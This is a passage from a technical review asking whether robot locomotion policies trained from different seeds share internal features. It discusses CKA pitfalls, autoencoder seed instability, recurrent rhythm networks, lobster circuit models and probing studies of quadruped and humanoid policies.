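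Researchers can also compare how activity changes over time, which does not require matching the units of one network to those of the other. They can look for fixed points, which are states the system stays in once it reaches them, and limit cycles, which are loops that nearby states settle into. They can then check whether two systems have the same number of stable limit cycles and recover from disturbances equally fast. Large comparisons of recurrent networks, which have memory, rely on this approach. A policy without memory has no dynamics of its own, so its limit cycle belongs to the body and the policy together. If one such policy makes a robot trot and another makes it pace, comparing their cycles may only confirm that the gaits differ.

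### Which states to test on

CKA compares the two tables row by row, so each row has to come from the same input in both. Two image classifiers can be given the same pictures, but policies with different gaits take their robots through different states. If each table is built from its own policy's states, the score depends on how the time steps happen to line up.

Suppose two robots use identical networks with the features sin φ and cos φ, but one robot steps twice as fast. When the slow robot is at phases 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, the fast one is at 0, π, 2π and 3π. Every entry of XᵀY is then zero, and so is CKA, although the networks are the same. Conversely, networks with unrelated features can score highly if their robots step at the same rate.

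Feeding both networks the same states produces matched pairs of activations to compare. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) uses one random batch of states to compare policies outside robotics, with a separate CKA score for each layer. For legged robots, random combinations of joint angles would include many postures that neither policy ever reaches, so the test states should come from actual movement.

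The choice of states can then determine the result. For example, a trotting policy might compute sin φ by combining all four legs with the signs that suit a trot. One pacing policy might combine the legs with the signs that suit a pace, while another might read only the right front leg. The table gives the CKA between the trotting policy's phase signal and that of each pacing policy, at the same four phases as before.

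| Test states | Trot signs and pace signs | Trot signs and right front leg |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy's own, lined up by phase | 1 | 1 |
| The trotting policy's states for both | Undefined: the pace signal is always 0 | 1 |
| Trotting and pacing states pooled | 0 | 0.5 |

Each choice can mislead in its own way:

- With each policy's own states, lining up the rows by phase hides differences in how the networks compute it. Any two signals that follow the same rhythm will match.
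- With the other policy's states, a network may face postures it never met in training. A mismatch there may not matter for anything it normally does. Agreement can mislead as well: the right front leg and the trot signs match perfectly during a trot and come apart only during a pace.
- With pooled states, the difference between the gaits can swamp everything else. If each network in the middle column of the table also has a unit that is 1 during trotting and −1 during pacing, CKA jumps from 0 to 0.94. Such a unit could simply be passing on an input that differs between the gaits, such as body height.

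A pooled set is probably the best starting point, as long as researchers first subtract each gait's average activity and also report scores for trotting and pacing states separately. In the last example, subtracting the averages brings CKA back to 0.

The states a policy visits also depend on how it picks its actions. PPO policies output probabilities, so one can draw an action at random from them or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two methods on video games. In one game, the same networks averaged 5.93 points with random draws and 0.60 with the most probable action, which is worse than random play. A study that collects states in only one of these ways could miss much of what a policy does.

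### Baselines

A CKA of 0.8 between two policies means little by itself and should first be compared with each policy's similarity to the raw inputs. All HalfCheetah policies receive the same 17 numbers, so hidden layers that mostly pass them on will resemble each other without having learned any common features. If two policies are no more similar to each other than each is to the inputs, the score is not evidence of universality.

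A second check is to compare untrained networks. Random weights mix the inputs but preserve much of their structure, so two untrained policies can also look alike inside. Only similarity beyond that between untrained policies can be a result of training.

Comparing trained policies that have the same gait but different seeds shows how much the seed alone changes the features. If two trotting policies typically have a similarity score of 0.7, a score of 0.7 between a trotting and a pacing policy is not evidence that gait affects the features. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) uses similar reasoning for image classifiers. Canonical correlations between networks from different seeds are well below 1 even before a short phase of further training, so the paper measures whether that phase changes them.

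Small samples also inflate CKA. For two unrelated layers with p independent units each, tested on n states, the score is about p / (n + p). With 256 units, the score is 0.5 for 256 states and about 0.025 for 10,000 states. Successive states of a walking robot are so similar that 10,000 of them may contain far less information than 10,000 independent states would. Shuffling the rows of one table and recalculating CKA shows what score to expect by chance.

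### Feature-finding tools have seeds too

CKA gives one number for a whole layer. Many researchers compare individual features using sparse autoencoders, but these also start from random weights, so two of them can find different features in the same network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, using a Gemini model that converts text into lists of numbers. They trained autoencoders of three widths (numbers of features), with two seeds each. They then paired the features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

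| Width | Matching features | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The model was the same throughout, so the mismatches came from the autoencoders. Two policies could therefore be identical inside even if only 55% of the features matched between autoencoders of the largest width trained separately on each. Match rates for robot policies may differ from those for text models, but there is the same risk of mistaking differences between autoencoders for differences between policies.

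The wide autoencoders still had far more matching features in absolute terms, and Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders recover common features reliably and rare ones less so. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which used a stricter cutoff of 0.9, the share of features with a close match in another seed rose during training but reached only 20% after 200 million examples. Across nine seeds in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), the number of features unique to one autoencoder fell only slowly as seeds were added.

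Whether a feature seems meaningful is not a reliable test either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2 with others trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many features recurred across autoencoder seeds for the trained model and few did for the random one, yet an automatic method for describing features could still give the random model's features high scores.

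Robotics researchers have begun to check whether the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random seed. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) studied two robot-arm policies, X-VLA and Cosmos. For each policy, they trained five autoencoders with different seeds on the same recorded activity. The most stable features switched on and off at similar times in all five. This suggests that those features reflect something in the policy, although the comparison covers only the five most stable features during one recorded episode. The result is not evidence for or against universality, because each policy was a single published network and only the autoencoder's seed varied.

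A study of universality has to vary both the policy and the autoencoder. For each policy, researchers could train several autoencoders, keep the features that recur across them, and then look for those features in other policies. Directions in two policies' layers are not directly comparable, so researchers would have to match features by their activity on the same test states.

### Separating gait from mechanism

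To find out whether policies with different gaits also have different mechanisms, researchers would have to train many seeds with the same algorithm and reward, then group the successful runs by gait. If 20 runs trot and 20 pace, there are 380 pairs with the same gait and 400 with different gaits, and researchers can compare the average internal similarity of the two groups of pairs.

| Same-gait pairs | Different-gait pairs | Likely explanation |
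|---|---|---|
| Similar | Equally similar | The gaits share features and differ mainly in the readout |
| Similar | Less similar | The features depend on the gait |
| Dissimilar | Equally dissimilar | The features depend on the seed, whatever the gait |

The bottom row would be the worst result for universality, and a study that looked only at movement would miss it.

Each run appears in 39 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. One can test the difference by shuffling the gait labels among the runs many times and counting how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. With only three runs per gait, there are ten ways to divide the six runs into two equal groups, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1. With five runs per gait, there are 126 ways, and the p-value can fall below 0.01.

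The groups should also have similar returns, or the comparison may reflect differences in performance instead of gait. If one policy limps on the left and another on the right, the second network should receive mirrored states. Otherwise, two networks with the same mechanism will look different. Unequal familiarity with the test states is harder to deal with. States from a trot are familiar to trotting policies but not to a pacing policy. Adding states that both groups visit, such as the first steps from a standing start, would reduce this problem.

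Similarity shows at most that two networks contain the same features, so the last step is to change the matched features and see how the robots move. If a trotting policy represents phase as sin φ and cos φ, briefly rotating these features by a quarter of a cycle should shift the timing of its legs accordingly. The same change to the matching features of a pacing policy should shift its legs by the same amount. An equally large change in a random direction should not produce this shift.

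*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) provides a precedent from image models. It matches a feature found by one autoencoder to features found by others, removes it through each of them, and uses autoencoders with random directions as a control. Removing features is necessary because networks that behave alike can respond differently to the removal. Most pairs of bracket-tracking networks trained from different seeds behaved almost identically, but even after the best alignment, the effects of removing each of ten components correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 between the two networks.

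A simpler experiment is to freeze the hidden layers of a trotting policy and retrain only its readout to produce a pace. If the retrained policy paces as well as one trained to pace from scratch, the trotting policy's features are sufficient for both gaits. Repeating the experiment with randomly initialized hidden layers would show how much of that performance is possible without learned features.

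## Can networks that behave alike work differently inside?

Two robots can move the same way while their policies compute the movement differently. If this is common, matching gaits are poor evidence of matching features, and watching a robot reveals little about how its policy works.

A small example shows that it is possible. Suppose a motor command has to equal q₁ + q₂, the sum of two joint angles. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two networks can compute this sum in different ways:

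Network A: ReLU(q₁ + q₂) − ReLU(−q₁ − q₂)

Network B: ReLU(q₁) − ReLU(−q₁) + ReLU(q₂) − ReLU(−q₂)

Networks A and B give the same command for every pair of joint angles, so no test of behavior can tell them apart. But the hidden units of network A respond only to the sum of the angles, so its hidden layer contains no information about the difference between them. Network B has separate hidden units for each joint.

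Other internal differences affect behavior only when conditions change. For example, one trotting policy might compute its phase from the right front leg's sensor, and another from the average of all four legs' sensors. If the right front sensor fails and reads zero, the first policy loses its phase signal, while the second keeps three quarters of its signal's strength. The two robots would then move differently, even though they moved identically before the failure.

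### One hundred copies of one taxi driver

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) tested for such hidden differences in policies for a simulated taxi. The taxi delivers passengers until it has completed five jobs or run out of fuel. The policy receives ten numbers: the coordinates of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, the fuel level, the number of completed jobs, and two flags for whether a passenger is on board and whether the episode is over. Its six actions are driving in each of four directions, picking up a passenger and dropping one off.

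The team computed an optimal policy and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 networks, each with a different seed, to copy these actions. This method, called behavioral cloning, gives every network the same training data.

New passengers appear at random places, so a few test drives can't prove that two policies behave identically. Gross and colleagues therefore mapped everything that could happen under each policy. From the starting state, a program computed the policy's action, added every state that could follow, and continued until it found no new states. The 100 policies produced ten different maps. Eighty-two policies shared the same map, so they behaved identically, and they always finished all five jobs. The other 18 failed at least some of the time.

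The team compared the 82 policies internally using saliency, a measure of how much a small change in each input would change the network's output. They ranked each policy's ten inputs by overall saliency, and the rankings differed. The paper lists 21 policies that share their ranking with at least one other, and even these have nine different rankings.

The differences are modest, however. The top five inputs are the same in all nine rankings: the flag for the end of the episode, the fuel level, the taxi's two coordinates and the flag for a passenger on board. The end-of-episode flag always comes first, although it presumably never changes while the taxi is driving. The rankings differ only in the order of fuel and the coordinates, and in the order of the five less important inputs. A tiny difference in saliency could also be enough to make two inputs swap places.

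Saliency, like integrated gradients, reveals little about hidden features, and it would give networks A and B identical scores. Different rankings mean that the taxi policies' outputs respond differently to some input changes, even though the preferred action is the same in every state the taxi reaches. The policies could have the same hidden features with different readouts, or different features altogether.

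The differences between the policies had consequences. The team took five of the 82 policies, all with different rankings, and required each to do more than five jobs. The table shows how likely each policy was to finish all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
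| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

An optimal policy can finish ten jobs, so the longer tasks were possible. But the number of completed jobs is one of the inputs, and the training data never required a taxi to keep driving after its fifth job, so training did not determine what the networks would do then. Gross and colleagues attribute the divergence to the internal differences. They did not test policies with the same ranking, which might have diverged just as much.

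The result may not carry over fully to walking robots. The taxi task has a small set of discrete states and actions, so researchers can prove that two policies behave identically. Motor commands are continuous, so two robot policies would almost never match exactly, and researchers would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Cloning also removes the feedback between a policy and its own training data, which is a major source of divergence in reinforcement learning.

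### Recurrent networks that produce rhythms

Larger studies have directly compared hidden activity, mostly in recurrent networks, which have memory. Neuroscientists use these networks as models of brain circuits and usually train them on examples of the correct output.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The task most like walking was to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by the input. For each task, they combined four types of network, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 seeds.

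They compared the geometry of the networks' hidden activity, using a version of canonical correlation, and found that the networks clustered by type and activation function. They also compared the arrangement of fixed points, where activity stops changing, and found that it mostly agreed across designs.

On the sine-wave task, activity ran around a loop, with a single fixed point in the middle for each frequency. Near a fixed point h\*, the activity h approximately follows

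hₜ − h\* ≈ J (hₜ₋₁ − h\*)

where J is a matrix that depends on the weights. Suppose that the main effect of J is to rotate the activity by 0.1 radians per step and move it 1% further from h\*. The activity then completes a turn in about 63 steps while spiraling outward, until the network's nonlinearity stops the growth and leaves a steady loop. In the trained networks, the speed of this rotation was close to the required frequency, with small but systematic differences between designs.

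This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any network that produced the sine wave this way would have a fixed point inside the loop. The activity in these networks stayed roughly in a plane, and when a point moves smoothly in a plane, any closed loop it follows must surround a fixed point. On another task, which required remembering three binary values, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, because their method could not compare them. Less than 10% of the networks were discarded, but these were the most likely to have a different solution.

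The differences in geometry are also weak evidence about the effect of seeds, because they came mainly from the type of network and the activation function, which studies of divergent gaits usually hold constant. The clusters suggest that networks with the same design and different seeds have fairly similar geometry, which favors universality. But some of this similarity comes from the design rather than from learning. On the third task, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function were sometimes more alike than trained networks with different activation functions.

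Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, varied only the seed. They trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms, from slow to fast, in response to a brief signal. Training also adjusted how quickly each unit responded to its inputs. The score depended only on how much of the output's power lay in the correct frequency band, so it did not specify the exact waveform or how the units produced it, much as a locomotion reward does not specify the gait.

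All 20 networks learned the task, and their solutions shared some features. The two fastest rhythms depended on the fastest units. Holding the fastest 10% of units at their average activity reduced the power of both rhythms to practically zero in the typical network. When the slowest 10% were held at their average instead, the fastest rhythm still had 96% of its power and the next fastest had 79%. In most runs, the pattern of activity across units in the slowest rhythm was largely unrelated to the patterns in the other three.

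Other parts of the solution depended on the run. The correlation between the units' activity levels in the two fastest rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, so some networks used much the same units for both rhythms and others used more distinct sets. How networks switched between a given pair of rhythms also varied between runs. They could activate different units, shift the average activity of the whole network so that it became unstable at a different frequency, or change the relative timing of the units so that their contributions canceled or added up.

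Weak universality predicts this. Someone who had studied one of these networks could expect the fast units to drive the fast rhythms in another, but would have to examine that network to learn how it switched between rhythms.

### Tasks with several solutions

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found larger differences. They trained 400 networks of the same type, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart, then has to wait the same interval before producing its own pulse.

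Some networks solved this task with a single countdown. The first pulse starts it at 50. If the second pulse arrives after 30 steps, the countdown is at 20, and the pulse resets it to 30. The network responds when the countdown reaches zero. Other networks used separate paths of activity for the two intervals, and in some cases the activity looped until the second pulse arrived.

Both methods give the correct output on the training intervals, but they behave differently on longer ones. If the second pulse doesn't come within 50 steps, the countdown runs out and the network responds too early, while a network that circles in a loop can keep waiting for the pulse.

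When the team reduced each network's activity to a diagram of its main states and transitions, four types of solution covered 93% of the 400 networks. Although the networks' outputs in training were all correct, a classifier could partly predict a network's type from its hidden activity on the training intervals. That activity therefore partly indicated how the network would behave in new conditions.

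Turner and colleagues also found that different types of network tended to reach different solutions. One solution never appeared in the 400 standard networks but was the most common in a type with gates that control its memory. They concluded that the starting weights largely determined which solution a network of a given type reached. Starting weights may matter less in reinforcement learning, where Bjorck and colleagues found that these weights hardly predicted a run's score.

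Turner and colleagues suspect that their networks differed so much, while those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues mostly agreed, because of when the tasks required output. The earlier tasks required an informative output at every step, while theirs required one only at the end of a trial, which leaves the network free to do almost anything before then. They checked one of the earlier tasks, in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals, and found that the networks' responses to unfamiliar inputs differed somewhat but not qualitatively.

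Walking partly resembles each kind of task. A policy has to produce useful motor commands at every step, which should limit the possible mechanisms, but the reward doesn't specify which commands. Once two policies have settled on the same gait, their outputs are almost as tightly specified as a sine wave. If the conjecture is right, policies with the same gait should have fairly similar mechanisms, but the conjecture hasn't been tested on robots.

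### What makes solutions agree

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions that increase or reduce differences between seeds. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including sine-wave generation, with 50 seeds for each condition. They stopped training at a fixed level of error so that the networks in each group performed about equally well.

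The team then measured the spread between seeds at three levels:

- For dynamics, they approximated how each network's activity changes from one step to the next with a matrix, and compared the matrices after the best rotation.
- For weights, they compared the connections after putting the units in the best matching order.
- For behavior, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay within it, and measured how much the errors varied between networks.

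The table shows how four changes affected agreement between seeds.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that favor simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

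The team made tasks harder mainly by adding channels, so that a network had to produce, for example, several sine waves at once. As requirements are added, fewer ways of organizing the activity can meet them all, which would explain why the dynamics became more alike. If the same holds for robots, policies for a humanoid on rough ground should have more similar dynamics across seeds than policies for HalfCheetah, which can run with little more than a simple rhythm.

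Feature learning is the extent to which a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. Strengthening it made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behavior on longer trials less alike. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks fitted the training conditions too closely. Two networks can have similar dynamics in familiar conditions and still respond differently in new ones.

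The effect of size also depends on the strength of feature learning. Larger networks agreed more when the team held that strength constant. Under standard training, widening a network often weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics less consistent.

These results concern dynamics more than features. When the team used canonical correlation to compare the geometry of the networks' hidden activity, the four changes affected it differently from the dynamics. A harder task may therefore make networks' activity evolve in more similar ways without making their features more alike.

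Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gives more direct evidence about hidden representations. Park trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The models received only a code number for each city, not its coordinates. The seven tasks included calculating the distance between two cities and the angle formed by three.

Models trained on a single task organized the cities differently, and even models trained on the same task with different seeds varied substantially. Training on two tasks made the models more alike, even those with no task in common. Average CKA between models with no shared task rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, and adding a third task did not raise it further in those layers. Differences between seeds also shrank. Nearly all the single-task models were accurate too, so the differences in how they organized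 the cities could not be detected from their answers.

Park used only three seeds per condition, and the task is very different from walking. Every city task depends on the same hidden coordinates, whereas a robot already receives most of what it needs as input, except gait phase. If the finding also holds for locomotion, policies trained to walk, turn and climb would be more likely to represent phase the same way across seeds than policies trained only to run forward.

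### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Training may favor one of several solutions to a task, so agreement between seeds doesn't prove that only one exists. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, searched for the others. They first trained networks to add up one of two noisy signals, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All of these networks found the same solution, storing the running total as a position along a line of approximate fixed points, where activity stays put until new input moves it.

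The team then trained a new network to minimize

task error + λ × S

S measures how well a weighted sum of the new network's activity predicts the activity of an earlier network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparison leaves out the part of the activity that drives the output, because all networks that give the right answer must share it.

The direction of the prediction matters. If the penalty measured how well the old network predicts the new one, the new network could lower the penalty by adding irrelevant activity while keeping a complete copy of the old solution. Adding such activity can also push CKA close to zero, so a low CKA score doesn't prove that two networks use different solutions.

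The penalized network also learned the task, but its activity oscillated instead of moving along a line of fixed points. The ordinary networks' dynamics differed far less from one another than from those of the penalized network. The method also produced networks that stored binary values without fixed points. Some of the alternative solutions outperformed the standard ones in difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

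Universality is a claim about what training produces, so these alternatives don't refute it. They show that the agreement came from the training method as well as the task, and a different method might not produce it. The same search could be useful in robotics. If researchers could train a second HalfCheetah policy with the same gait as the first but very different hidden activity, they would know that the gait doesn't require the first policy's features. The two policies would still receive the same sensor readings, which limits how different their activity could be.

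Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, examine why training favors one solution. Their simplest task is to store a number and reproduce it after a delay τ. Stored activity normally decays, but feedback can sustain it. In the direction that drives the output, activity changes at (α − 1) times its current value, where α is the strength of the feedback. When α is close to 1, the feedback nearly cancels the decay and the number persists. This solution uses the smallest weights, and ordinary training from small starting weights finds something close to it.

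If the goal is instead to keep total activity low, the best networks store the number as a faint signal, pass it along a chain of units, and amplify it just before the output. Total activity can't fall below τ/N, where N is the number of units, so longer chains can be less active. But the amplification makes the network more sensitive to noise. Networks with the same output can have very different mechanisms, depending on whether training favors small weights, low activity or resistance to noise. Energy penalties have a similar effect on gaits, except that differences between gaits are visible from outside.

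### Rhythms in lobsters and evolved walkers

Biologists have studied the same question in circuits that control rhythmic movement. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. In the model, a pacemaker neuron fires in bursts and inhibits two other neurons, which fire in turn as they recover.

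They gave each of the seven connections five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. They used five versions of two neurons and six versions of the third. They simulated every combination, which took 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the correct order. In a stricter test, which compared 15 measures of timing with recordings from 99 lobsters, 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the natural range on every measure. Among these circuits, six of the seven connections appeared at every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, between the two follower neurons, was almost always weak or absent, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

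The team picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that matched it to within 10% on all 15 measures. They did the same for a fast and a slow rhythm. In all three groups, most connection strengths still varied over the whole range, even though the rhythms were nearly identical. The speed of the rhythm depended mainly on which version of the pacemaker the circuit had.

The study by Prinz and colleagues shows which circuits are possible, but not which ones evolution or training would produce. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined the conclusion that real circuits vary this widely. Prinz and colleagues also varied connection strengths within one basic plan, so many of their circuits probably work by the same mechanism with different parameter values.

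A more recent study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, searched for such circuits by simulated evolution, which is closer to training. In one set of circuits selected for similar timing, all produced the same order of events, yet seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range. The sample was too small to show how the parameters compensate for one another.

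In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) evolved populations of central pattern generators (CPGs), neural circuits that produce a rhythm without needing rhythmic input, to make a simulated body walk. The circuits had three, four or five neurons, and their connections and other parameters varied considerably.

Despite this variety, the circuits followed some general principles. The ten best circuits of each size could be divided into modules, groups of neurons that can each settle into several stable outputs. A module holds one output until activity in another module makes that output unstable, then switches to a different one. This switch destabilizes the next module, and so on until the cycle starts again. Knowing this principle would help someone analyze a new circuit, but they would still have to find out which neurons form the modules and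 in what order the modules switch.

Beer and colleagues attributed the combination of shared principles and individual variety to many-to-one relationships at each stage. Different parameters can produce the same neural dynamics, different dynamics can produce the same movement, and different movements can score equally well. They also found that relating neural activity to behavior required analyzing the mechanics of the body. For example, a burst of activity that swings a leg forward in one posture may do nothing useful in another.

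They saw no compelling reason to expect circuits with more neurons to divide into functional parts without other constraints. If policy networks, which often have hundreds of units, also lack such divisions, two networks may control the same gait without containing separate parts that researchers could match.

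## What has been found inside control policies, and does it recur across seeds?

Most studies of the inside of a control policy examine a single trained network, which can show that a feature is possible but not how often training produces it. If a feature appears in the only policy examined, it could still occur in as few as 5% of seeds (at 95% confidence). If it appears in 15 policies out of 15, that minimum rises to 82%.

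### Movement phases in one HalfCheetah policy

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato trained one HalfCheetah policy, with two hidden layers of 256 units, using TD3 for *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*. It earned an average return of about 9,668, so it ran roughly 500 meters per episode at about 10 meters per second.

They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps and placed each state the robot visited on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together. They then tried dividing the map into different numbers of groups, from 2 to 20, and kept the number that made the next group easiest to predict from the current one. This gave ten groups, which they call phases.

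In phase 0 the cheetah is in the air with its legs stretched out. It lands on the front leg in phase 1, pulls in the rear leg in phases 2 and 3, leans back in phase 4 and takes off again in phase 5. It usually spends only one time step in each phase, so the cycle lasts about 0.3 seconds.

After phase 5, the robot returned directly to phase 0 276 times. The other 244 times, it continued through phases 6 to 9, landing on the rear leg or both legs and jumping again before returning to phase 0. From each of the other phases, more than 70% of transitions went to a single next phase.

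One policy alternated between two movement cycles within the same episodes. Yasui and colleagues suggest that the longer cycle occurs when the robot fails to return directly to phase 0, so it may be a recovery from a poor takeoff rather than a second gait. Either way, policies trained from different seeds could both have the two cycles but use them at different rates.

To find out which inputs mattered in each phase, the team fitted simpler models that predict each motor command as a sum of separate curves, one per input. These models explained 61% to 90% of the variance in the commands. The torso's pitch velocity (how fast it rotates forward or backward) contributed more to the commands when the robot was about to enter phase 6 than when the robot was about to return to phase 0. The team concludes that the policy switches cycles according to this momentum.

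This evidence is a correlation. A torso that rotates backward faster will probably land differently under any policy because of the physics. To separate this effect from the policy's response to pitch velocity, one could give the policy a false reading of pitch velocity in phase 5 without changing the body's motion. If the robot then changed cycles, the policy's response would be the cause.

A more serious limitation for universality is that the analysis did not use the network's hidden activity. Yasui and colleagues describe the phases as something the policy has acquired internally, but they found them in the states the robot visited and fitted the simpler models to states and actions. Any controller that makes HalfCheetah run rhythmically would produce similar phases, even the sensor-free oscillators of Raffin and colleagues, which have no hidden layer. The ten phases describe how the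 cheetah moves, but they do not show whether the network represents gait phase.

### Thirty policies for one quadruped

*Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample, 30 policies trained with PPO for a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, on flat ground. Half were ordinary networks and half used SimBa, a design that rescales the inputs and hidden activity and adds shortcuts around layers. Each design came in three sizes, with five seeds per size.

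The team studied each policy's Jacobian, a table showing how much each of the 12 motor commands changes when each of the 48 inputs changes slightly. They averaged this table over a set of states and calculated its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total response that lies along the i-th independent direction. A policy that responds equally strongly along four directions has an effective rank of 4. A policy whose response is split 75% and 25% between two directions has an effective rank of about 1.75.

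Over all states, the two designs had nearly the same average rank, 9.77 for SimBa and 9.85 for ordinary networks. They differed in how much the rank changed between states with at most one foot on the ground ("swing") and states with at least three ("stance"). The rank was higher in swing than in stance by 1.36 on average for SimBa, but by only 0.11 for ordinary networks. All 15 SimBa policies had a larger difference than any of the 15 ordinary ones.

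This property recurs across seeds, but it is a weak form of agreement because rank is only the number of directions, not which directions they are. If one policy responded only to the left front knee and another only to body tilt, both would have a rank of 1. The Jacobian, like saliency, can't distinguish networks that compute the same commands through different hidden features. Tommaselli and colleagues did not match features between seeds.

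The meaning of the swing-stance difference is also uncertain. The comparison leaves out states with two feet on the ground, which are normal in a trot, and counts standing still as stance, so it may partly contrast moving with standing. With inputs measured in raw units instead of standardized ones, the gap between the designs was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.23). Ordinary networks also developed a swing-stance difference when PPO made twice as many passes over each batch of data.

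The team also measured the effective rank of the hidden activity. On flat ground, SimBa policies used roughly 20 more dimensions than ordinary ones on Spot, the four-legged ANYmal-D and the two-legged H1. In the separate simulation that prepared Spot policies for the real robot, ordinary networks used more dimensions, about 20 compared with about 12 for the two smallest SimBa networks. That comparison had only one run per network size.

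Ten of the policies from this second simulation, five of each design, then ran on a real Spot. SimBa policies had less jitter (the share of joint motion made up of vibrations faster than 10 hertz) on average, but the difference on the real robot was not statistically significant. In simulation, policies with a higher Jacobian rank had less jitter, with a rank correlation of −0.65. But the correlation was −0.10 among ordinary networks and +0.40 among SimBa networks, so the overall figure mostly reflects the difference between the designs. The ten policies all had different architectures, so the hardware tests don't measure variation across seeds.

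### Probes in a humanoid and a Go1

In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked directly at the hidden activity of recurrent policies. They used PPO to train two policies to climb stairs without cameras, one for a humanoid and one for the four-legged Unitree Go1. During training, each network also had to predict its body velocity, its noise-free sensor readings and the surrounding terrain height at the next time step. The finished policies did not use these predictions as inputs.

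After training, the team fitted linear probes at three successive layers. The table shows the results for the humanoid at the last hidden layer before the motor commands. A score (R²) of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

| Variable | How it entered the network | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All sensor inputs together | Input and reconstruction target | 0.97 |
| Joint velocities | Input and reconstruction target | 0.50 |
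| Rotation speed of the body | Input and reconstruction target | 0.46 |
| Linear velocity of the body | Reconstruction target only | 0.76 |
| Terrain heights | Reconstruction target only | 0.54 |

Training either supplied or explicitly required every one of these variables. Finding them in ten more seeds would confirm that the reconstruction works, but not that learning to walk by itself leads networks to represent velocity or terrain. The team also trained a version without any reconstruction, which made less progress on difficult terrain. Probing several seeds of that version would test universality better, but the published probes are for the version with reconstruction.

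Rotation speed and joint velocities are both inputs, yet a linear probe could recover only about half of their variance near the output. Sensor noise may explain some of the loss. Still, a policy evidently does not carry every input forward unchanged, so researchers cannot assume that an input will be easy to find in a late layer.

Results were broadly similar on the two robots. A probe predicted the direction of gravity, which indicates body tilt, with a score of 0.85 on the Go1 and 0.69 on the humanoid. For the network's own reconstruction of the terrain heights, the scores were 0.72 and 0.92. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1 represents terrain more through its body's orientation, while the humanoid represents the local ground more explicitly. With only one policy per robot, the differences could equally come from the seed.

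### Variables for every gait and variables for one

Body tilt, rotation speed and foot contact are useful to almost any walking policy. Other variables, such as the diagonal-pair signal from the trot formula, are useful only in one gait. Gait phase is in between, since every rhythmic gait has a phase but the best way to compute it depends on the gait.

The generally useful variables are the ones most likely to appear in every network, but their recurrence may mean very little. Suppose that the first hidden layer of a HalfCheetah policy has 256 units with random weights, and ignore the units' nonlinearity for the moment. The hidden activity is then

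h = W x

where x holds the 17 inputs and W is a table of random numbers with 256 rows and 17 columns. The columns of such a table are almost certainly independent, so one can recover the inputs exactly:

x = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ h

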